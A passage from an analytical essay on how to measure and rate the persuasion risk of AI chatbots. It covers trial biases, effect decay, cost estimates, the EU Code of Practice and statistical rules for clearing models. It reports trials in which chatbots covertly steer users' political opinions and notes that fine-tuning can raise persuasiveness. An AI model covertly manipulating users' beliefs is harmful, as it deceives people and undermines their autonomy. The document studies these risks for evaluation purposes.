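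Researchers can reduce both problems by recruiting people whose identity they can check. Velez and colleagues emailed single-use codes to people on official lists of registered voters. They sent 4.97 million invitations and enrolled 4,423 people, fewer than one in a thousand. Because so few enrolled, it is very uncertain how typical the participants were, although they were almost certainly real people.

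### Answers meant to please the researchers

A participant who has just talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy can easily guess the purpose of the trial, and may raise their rating of the policy to be helpful. This is called a demand effect. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the openly persuasive conversation noticed its purpose. They rated the assistant 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" than people who had a neutral chat did.

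Participants can notice a study's purpose without going along with it. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis didn't consistently change them. Those experiments didn't involve talking to a chatbot, though, and people may feel more pressure to give the expected answer after a chatbot has argued with them for ten minutes.

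Contests between AI and human persuaders put a rough upper limit on how much participants' wish to please the researchers inflates the measured effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat. The workers' listeners had as much reason to please the researchers as the AI's listeners did. If the wish to please adds the same amount to every persuasive conversation, it adds at most 4.7 points, unless the workers' arguments moved opinion the other way. Under the same assumption, it explains none of the AI's 8.2-point lead over those workers.

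Researchers can measure the bias from participants' wish to please them by telling half the participants that they expect ratings to rise and the other half that they expect ratings to fall. If the estimated effects in the two groups are 11 and 9 points, the wish to please can't account for much of either. Asking for people's opinions weeks later, in a survey that looks unrelated, also helps.

### People who leave before the second rating

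Randomly assigned groups stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. A long argument with a chatbot is more tiring than a short control task, and the people who drop out may be those it annoys most.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude with campaign videos. In the first experiment, 0.2% of people who watched an unrelated video gave no rating afterwards, compared with 0.8% of people who talked to an openly artificial assistant and 2.3% of people whose chatbot posed as a teacher. In the second experiment, the figure reached 2.9% after chats about transgender rights.

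Suppose 3% more people drop out of a chat than out of the control task. Those who stay move 10 points towards the model's position, and those who left would have moved 10 points away from it. The true average is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 9.4, so dropout adds 0.6 points to the measured effect. This hardly matters for showing that a model persuades. But if a new model argues so insistently that 3% more people quit than with its predecessor, the error could be more than half of the apparent gap between the two models.

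Giving the control group an equally long chat makes the groups more alike, but the conspiracy trial with GPT-5.2 still lost twice as many people from the persuasive dialogue as from the control chat. The remaining remedy is to recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about everyone who left. This works well when 3% of participants are missing but badly when a third are, as in Chen and colleagues' follow-up survey five weeks later.

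### Control groups that change too

In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group reads one-sided cards, which can also persuade people. If the cards move people by 4 points and the chat moves them by 10, the measured difference is 6 points no matter how many people take part. A reader who takes this difference for the model's whole effect will underestimate that effect by 4 points. Adding a third group that reads nothing about the topic would let researchers measure the effect of the cards.

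Even a neutral chat might influence the control group. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the control group talked about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Talking about recycling might make people more willing to sign a petition about protecting trees, though it seems unlikely to affect one on facial recognition. Kelly and colleagues warn that control participants may also use AI on their own. Someone who asks a chatbot about the policy during the trial has received part of the treatment, which makes the estimated effect too small.

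### Effects that fade

All the biases so far distort a trial's estimate of what it measures. An accurate estimate can also mislead, because a risk rating concerns something other than what the trial measures. Most trials measure opinion minutes after the conversation. The table shows how much of the change in opinion remained when researchers asked again.

| Trial and topic | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
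|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 after about ten months | about 14% |

The effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect that fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months had shrunk by the same proportion each week, about 80% of it would have remained after five weeks. In the immigration trial, only 57% remained. The trials differ in topic and model, so this is only a rough pattern. Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer, since the original conspiracy trial found that the reduction in belief persisted after two months.

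The AI's effect fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led people by 1.5 points, but that is much less alarming than the lead measured on the day.

How much fading matters depends on the harm. An immediate rating overstates the danger of a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election, but not the danger of a conversation that ends with a bank transfer.

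### Opinions and actions

Harm usually comes from what people do, and the evidence on whether AI changes what people do is mixed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which talking to a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website, so the signatures were more than polite answers.

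The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies. The differences in signing between strategies were statistically significant (p = 0.002). A developer who used opinion ratings to find the most dangerous prompt could easily pick the one least likely to make people act.

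The likely reason is that the conversations affected two groups differently. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A model can get supporters to act without changing anyone's mind, and a trial that records only opinions would miss this.

Persuasion had smaller effects on more demanding actions. In the first experiment, people gave the campaign about 8 pence more of their bonus. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising contest, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. A rise in petition signing therefore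 doesn't show that votes or savings would change as easily.

### Paid attention and what it costs

Trials pay people to listen, so even a large trial doesn't measure how many people a persuader could get into a conversation outside it. The number persuaded is the number reached multiplied by the share of them who change their minds. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that research has concentrated too much on that share.

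Chen and colleagues put a price on both. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The published version gives the range as $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The calculation starts from a rise of about 5 percentage points in support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, a month after people watched a video or talked to the chatbot. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per view. A conversation costs $2.39 with people recruited through Prolific, or $3.68 with those recruited through unpaid invitations in advertisements on Meta's social networks. Dividing the conversation costs by 0.05 gives $48 and $74 per person persuaded, respectively.

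Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody pays viewers to watch carefully. The median answer was 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points and gives $0.05/0.0005 = $100. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in this way. The table shows how much this choice matters.

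| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded, advertisement | Cost per person persuaded, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and people who choose to talk to a chatbot probably do pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start. But the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its survey effect as the advertisement does, which is impossible if the experts' median for advertisements is right. The estimate is best read as a lower limit on what chatbots cost in early 2025, not as evidence that they were cheaper than advertisements.

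Getting many people to talk to a chatbot is a separate obstacle. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 replied to the chatbot at least twice. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them. Recruiting Prolific's 110,000 American users would persuade only 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them under the 1% assumption, or 294,000 under the 14% assumption.

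People who volunteer for surveys may also be easier to persuade. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about basic income on Prolific and found effects of 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In the field experiment, the openly persuasive conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations. The two tests weren't identical, but the gap is a good reason not to apply a result from Prolific directly to voters.

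A company with a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy an audience, but it has to wait for users to bring up the subject. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks, so if election talk were spread evenly, there would be about two conversations about elections or voting for every five such users. But a few politically engaged users probably account for much of it, and their minds tend to be harder to change.

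Secretly steering users also has a commercial downside. People whose chatbot argued covertly were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send measurably fewer messages during the experiment, so this may be only a weak deterrent to covert steering.

### Why trials may understate the danger

Paying participants to attend and measuring the effect immediately mostly make AI persuasion look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Other features of these trials, such as weak prompting, make it look weaker. Chen and colleagues told Claude to keep each reply under 60 words and to write at an eighth-grade reading level. In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the AI to human length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Claude's instructions may therefore partly explain why it was found to be no more persuasive than campaign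 videos.

Old results can also understate what new models can do, but the tuition result in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues is not clear evidence of this. Newer models beat an advertisement on that question, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to do a few months earlier, but only because the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 percentage points to 13.5. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points in both experiments, even though the newer ones wrote about twice as much. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is better evidence that a rating can go out of date.

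A single short session may miss the influence of a chatbot that someone has used for months and trusts. Velez and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that trust in their chatbot rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert arguments had a larger effect on people who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further, which is evidence against a build-up from passing remarks. The experiment did not test eight weeks of dedicated persuasion, which a determined manipulator would attempt.

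Akbulut and colleagues write that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they kept the stakes small or hypothetical and explained the deception at the end of their trials. No ethical trial can copy a fraudster's chatbot that spends months exploiting someone's loneliness or debts. Low stakes can make the risk look smaller than it is, but they can also make it look larger, because people may give up a bonus of a pound or two after a friendly chat and still guard their savings carefully.

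## What evidence should a persuasion rating require?

A developer should clear a model only when a trial has ruled out a dangerous effect. Failing to find a significant effect isn't enough, because a small trial will usually fail to find one. Existing standards call for careful trials with adequate statistical power, but they leave each developer to choose how large an effect counts as dangerous, the sample size, and the rule for turning a result into a rating.

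### The European code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is the nearest thing to an official standard. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code defines the risk mainly by its harmful outcomes. They think the process of manipulation also wrongs people, even if nothing bad comes of it. Under the code's definition, a trial that measures changes in belief and behaviour is more relevant than a count of manipulative techniques.

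The chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, which means that the results are as accurate as possible for the setting tested. Its examples of how to show this include "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power. These are only examples, so a company may offer other evidence instead. The chapter also gives no numbers, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether 210 people per model were enough.

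The list closely resembles one in a RAND working paper from the year before, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024). In it, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues warned that evaluations with low power can miss meaningful capabilities and exaggerate others. They suggested that standards should specify sample size, significance and power.

The code is stricter about thresholds. For each of its four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, and try to bring out the model's abilities at least as hard as a likely misuser would. That last requirement makes it hard to justify averaging a model's persuasiveness over strong and weak prompts, as Anthropic did in 2024. OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation, which seems to fall short of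 the code, although the company may have given regulators a fuller version.

The code also lets a company skip independent external evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".

That phrase could mean that the measured difference must be tiny, or that the sampling error must be tiny. Under the first reading, some dangerous models would pass by luck. With 50 people per group, the invented trial has a standard error of 3 points, so a model that was truly 3 points more persuasive than the reference would measure less than half a point ahead about 20% of the time. The second reading amounts to a non-inferiority test with an unstated margin. If "negligible" means 1 point, the test needs about 3,200 people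 per model, given the usual assumptions about opinions and first ratings. The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which favours the second reading.

A company would probably not use a human trial for this comparison, because such a trial is not a lightweight benchmark. An automated test would be quicker, but Anthropic found that models' ratings of arguments correlated poorly with people's, and Akbulut and colleagues found far more manipulation with simulated users than with real ones. An automated score is weak grounds for skipping an external evaluation until someone shows that it predicts persuasion in people.

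The reference model can also change. A model qualifies as a reference if it was on the market before the code came out or has since passed the full assessment, provided there is no other reason to doubt its safety. Companies may also disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk, so small gains could add up if a company updates its reference with every release.

### Guidelines for trials with people

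Most other guidance concerns human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers such studies from design to documentation, but its recommendations aren't requirements. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, leaves out some relevant details of human studies but offers preliminary advice on them in an appendix.

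The 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues are the most detailed, but they focus on human performance, so some need adapting for persuasion trials, where the participant is the model's target and not its user. Others apply directly, such as deciding before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice, and stating in the abstract whether the trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. If Google had done both for Gemini 3 Pro, readers would have known what its finding of no significant difference could rule out.

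Kelly and colleagues also define four levels of transparency:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Researchers report whether they preregistered the trial, shared the data and so on |
| Sharing | They put the plan, data, materials and code where others can use them |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that the plan came before the data and that the code produces the results |
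| Repeatability | Other people rerun the analysis, try reasonable alternatives and repeat the trial with new participants |

Kelly and colleagues recommend interpreting any study that reaches only the first level of their guidelines with caution. The first three levels are cumulative, so a developer that shows its data and dated plan only to an auditor doesn't reach the third, because it must first share them more widely. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

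### Why a stricter significance level can make a rating less safe

Kelly and colleagues recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They argue that early studies set precedents for a young field and that researchers have many chances to pick a flattering analysis. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that a chatbot persuades better than humans, where the main worry is a false positive.

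In a safety rating, a missed danger can be worse than a false alarm, and a stricter significance level makes misses more likely. If a developer plans a trial with 80% power at the 0.05 level and then applies the 0.005 level, the chance of missing the effect rises from 20% to 50%. Restoring 80% power takes 1.7 times as many people, which means about 7,000 per group instead of 4,100 to detect a 1-point difference between two models.

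Kelly and colleagues recommend planning for the larger sample, and they suggest equivalence tests for researchers who expect little or no effect. A developer who followed all of their advice would avoid most of this problem. The danger is that a developer might adopt only the strict significance level and then treat "not significant" as "safe".

Some threshold decisions already depend on statistical significance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without help from an AI model. Their framework counts the model's help as material only if the improvement is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed material help only for radiological weapons. This standard is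 good for establishing that a model helps attackers, but it can't establish that a model is safe, because an effect can miss the significance level either when the effect is small or when the trial has too few participants to detect it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares current safety testing with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. It argues that a trial supports a claim only in proportion to its power. It gives the example of a test with 520 harmful prompts. If a model responded harmfully to 1% of such prompts, all 520 responses would be harmless only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 0.1%, a clean result would occur 59% of the time, so it would be weak evidence against that rate.

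### Clearing a model by its upper bound

A better rule is to clear a model only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the danger line. This is a non-inferiority test with the danger line as its margin. Google's 2025 policy is to apply safeguards when the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. That is close to this rule, but Google hasn't published a numerical threshold for manipulation.

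Suppose that a model needs stronger safeguards if it moves opinion at least 5 points further than a fixed reference model does. A trial with 200 people per group estimates its lead at 3 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

3 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 5.5 points.

The developer can't clear the model, because a lead of 5 points is still plausible. The same result has a p-value of 0.046, so a developer who required p below 0.005 and treated every other result as safe would release the model.

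If the estimate stays at 3 points, lowering the upper bound to 5 requires a standard error of 1.22, which takes about 1.5 times as many people, or 305 per group. But even if the true lead is exactly 3, a new trial of that size has only about a 50% chance of clearing the model, because its estimate is as likely to land above 3 as below. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about 3.5 times the original sample, or 700 people per group.

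The table compares the rules for two models, a dangerous one with a true lead of exactly 5 points and a harmless one with a true lead of zero.

| People per group | Dangerous model passes if p is above 0.05 | Dangerous model passes if p is above 0.005 | Dangerous model passes by upper bound | Harmless model passes by upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 87% | 5% | 51% |
| 200 | 8% | 30% | 5% | 95% |
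| 800 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | over 99.9% |

A smaller trial makes the dangerous model more likely to pass under either significance rule, whereas under the upper-bound rule it only makes the harmless model more likely to fail. The significance rules also become too strict in large trials. With 800 people per group, a model with a true lead of 2 points, well below the danger line, has a 76% chance of being found significantly more persuasive than the reference at the 0.05 level. The same model would pass the upper-bound test 99% of the time.

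The upper bound accounts only for chance. If the design might understate a model's lead by a point, perhaps because the prompts were weak, the bound should be below 4 instead of 5. Meeting that limit with an estimate of 3 takes about six times the original sample instead of 1.5 times. A large bias can make it impossible to clear the model with any sample size, in which case the developer has to fix the design.

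This rule simplifies testing several outcomes or prompts. If a model must pass every test, evaluators don't need to correct for multiple tests, because extra tests can't raise a dangerous model's chance of passing them all. Extra tests do make it harder for a safe model to pass. A safe model with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has a 41% chance of passing all four.

A developer could still abuse the rule by repeating the trial until the model passes. A model exactly at the danger line has a 5% chance of passing each trial, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. The rule's reliability therefore depends on an accurate record of how many trials the developer ran.

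### Trials that others can combine

Combining every trial of a model removes the advantage of repeated attempts and gives a more precise estimate. Suppose a developer, a government institute and a university each test the same model with 200 people per group, and their estimates average 3 points. A single trial with that estimate could not clear the model, but the three combined have a standard error of 0.87 and an upper bound of 4.4, so the model passes. If the true lead also varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1 point, the bound rises to about 4.7.

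This works only if the trials measure nearly the same thing. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials, mostly outside persuasion. The interviewees wanted shared libraries of tasks and clearer conventions for control groups. A common protocol for persuasion could fix the topics, the wording of the rating scale, the length of the chat and the time of the second rating. It could also require the same control condition in every trial, so that nobody could lower a model's persuasion rating by giving the comparison group more persuasive cards. A flaw in the protocol would affect every trial that used it, so some trials should keep using other designs.

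Each trial should also include the same reference model, so that small gains from one release to the next can't add up unnoticed. Retesting the reference model also shows whether people have changed. If it moved opinion by 9 points in one year and 6 points two years later under the same protocol, people may have become harder to persuade, and researchers would need to account for that when interpreting the new model's results.

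The reference model has to stay the same, which can be hard to ensure. Another interviewee reported that a model began refusing more requests while a study was being planned, although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could guarantee access to fixed versions, or all laboratories could use an open-weight model as the reference, since anyone can keep a copy.

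If trials share each participant's data rather than only averages, analysts can apply the same exclusions and the same adjustment for first ratings to every trial. They can also test whether a model is more persuasive to some groups, which a single trial seldom has the power to do. Kelly and colleagues recommend depositing such data publicly with identifying details removed. This is difficult for persuasion trials because people reveal a lot about themselves in political conversations. The ratings could be public while a regulator or research institute keeps the transcripts. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested this kind of tiered access for sensitive studies.

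The laboratories should plan the joint analysis before they see the results. If they add five trials of equal size one by one and test the pooled data for a difference at the 0.05 level after each one, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 14%. A plan can correct for the repeated testing, and it also prevents anyone from dropping a trial because of its result.

All of this depends on knowing which trials exist. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Economists already partly address this problem by registering trials. According to the Center for Global Development, researchers registered about 1,650 trials in two economics registries in 2024, up from just under 1,000 in 2019. AI developers could use a similar register, and a public entry would only need to show that a trial had started, which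 model it tested and what the main outcome was.

In the EU, companies that follow the code must already send regulators all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. Regulators could compare those results with a register of trials that companies had started, and ask about any trial with no reported results.

### Using earlier models to interpret a new result

When a small trial gives a surprising result, earlier trials can help in judging how much of it is luck. Suppose that earlier models led the reference model by 3 points on average, and that their true leads varied with a standard deviation of 2. A new model's trial, with 50 people per group, gives a lead of 8 points with a standard error of 3. Bayesian analysis combines the two sources, weighting each by one divided by its variance:

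(3/2² + 8/3²) / (1/2² + 1/3²) = 4.5 points.

The earlier models get 69% of the weight and the new trial 31%, because the trial is less precise. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/2² + 1/3²) = 1.7 points.

If a lead above 5 points counts as dangerous, the combined analysis gives a 39% probability that the new model is dangerous. An analysis that left out the earlier models and treated all possible leads as equally likely beforehand would give 84%. If new models resemble earlier ones, 39% is the better figure, because a result of 8 points from such a small trial is more likely to reflect a modest lead plus good luck than a true lead of 8. Including the earlier models corrects the exaggeration that comes from paying attention only to striking results.

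This method could mislead if a new model doesn't resemble the earlier ones. Its developer might have trained it with far more computing power, for example, or specifically to persuade. If the model's true lead were 8 points, the method would estimate it at 4.5 on average, and repeating the analysis with other small samples would not correct the error. The method would therefore understate a jump in capability when a warning was most needed.

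The order of the earlier results can matter too, because averaging them would treat steady progress as random variation. For example, leads of 0.5, 2, 4 and 5.5 points average 3, with a spread of about 2. But if they came from four successive releases, the trend suggests a lead of about 7 for the next one, so a result of 8 would not be surprising.

The simplest solution is to run a larger trial. With 800 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.75 points and the new trial gets 88% of the weight in the combined estimate. A result of 8 points would then give a combined estimate of 7.4 points, and no reasonable assumption about earlier models would bring that estimate below the danger line.

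Analysts can also allow for a jump in advance. Suppose they give a jump a 10% probability and expect a model that has jumped to lead by about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3. After the small trial's result of 8, the probability of a jump rises to 18%, the combined estimate rises to 5.3 points, and the probability that the model is dangerous rises to about 50%. These numbers depend heavily on the 10%, which is a guess, so the developer should agree on it with a regulator before the trial and also publish the results for several other values.

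A further safeguard is to count earlier models' results as evidence but clear a new model only if its own trial is enough to clear it. In this example, the new trial alone has an upper bound of 12.9 points, so the model fails regardless of its predecessors' results. The combined estimate would still be useful for deciding how urgently to run a larger trial and which safeguards to prepare in the meantime.

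### Cost, delay and release dates

Rigorous trials can be too slow for a company that releases models every few months. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks over eight weeks, with or without AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year of full-time work. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

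Persuasion trials are much easier to run. At the hypothetical price of $5 per participant, two groups of 700 people cost $7,000, and researchers have collected data from samples of about that size in a week. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is enough for a large online trial if the protocol and ethics approval are ready. Neither cost nor delay is a good reason for a large developer to release a model after an inconclusive trial of immediate effects.

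A five-week follow-up won't fit into 20 business days, and neither will a study of people who use a chatbot for months. A developer could base the first rating on the immediate effect and revise it when the later results arrive, but shouldn't assume beforehand that the effect will fade.

METR proposes running detailed trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run for every release. Testing models together requires fewer participants. Five separate comparisons with a reference model need ten groups, but a joint trial needs only six, because all five models can share one reference group. METR also suggests a continuous trial for periods when regulators need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear.

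METR limits this proposal to releases that companies can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a chatbot on a company's own servers is too persuasive, the company can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can also train it further, and Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open model's persuasive effect by about half this way. Developers should therefore test an open-weight model before release, including a version they have trained to persuade.

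EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims, so they can't demand unlimited evidence. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* applies this principle to AI testing. A $7,000 trial is a trivial burden for the companies that make the most advanced models. Requiring a separate, fully powered trial for every country, language and age group at each release would be much harder to justify. Regulators could reserve those trials for models whose first result is close to the risk threshold.

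### Fixed numbers and judgement

Lawmakers could reasonably decide against writing a sample size or a danger line into law. In their 2024 working paper, Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards can hold back a young field or even do harm. They propose that a taskforce of independent researchers keep the EU's standards up to date. A limit of 5 points also means different things on different topics, and a company that knows the limit could choose topics on which people's opinions barely change.

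Expert judgement also has problems. METR reports that most of the specialists and skilled forecasters who predicted the biology trial's result were surprised that AI didn't significantly improve success across the main tasks combined. Experts were also too optimistic about nudges. People inside a company also have an incentive to reach a reassuring judgement, because it lets them release their product.

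The best compromise is for the developer to use its judgement to set the rating rule before the trial, then apply that rule to the result. It would choose the danger line, the reference model, the prompts, the error rate and the safety margin, explain each choice, and give them to a regulator or auditor before recruiting participants. The choices could change from one model to the next as researchers learn more. Once the developer had seen the result, it could depart from the original rule only if new evidence made the rule look wrong, and it would have to publish both ratings and its reasons.

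A single trial shouldn't decide the rating, however carefully the developer sets the rule. In their 2026 interview study, Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs. They suggest adding forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than studies can answer it. For persuasion, this could mean one large online trial of immediate effects, a smaller one with verified voters and a later follow-up, and monitoring of real use after release. If a model passes the online trial but monitoring reveals a successful influence campaign, the developer should reopen the rating.
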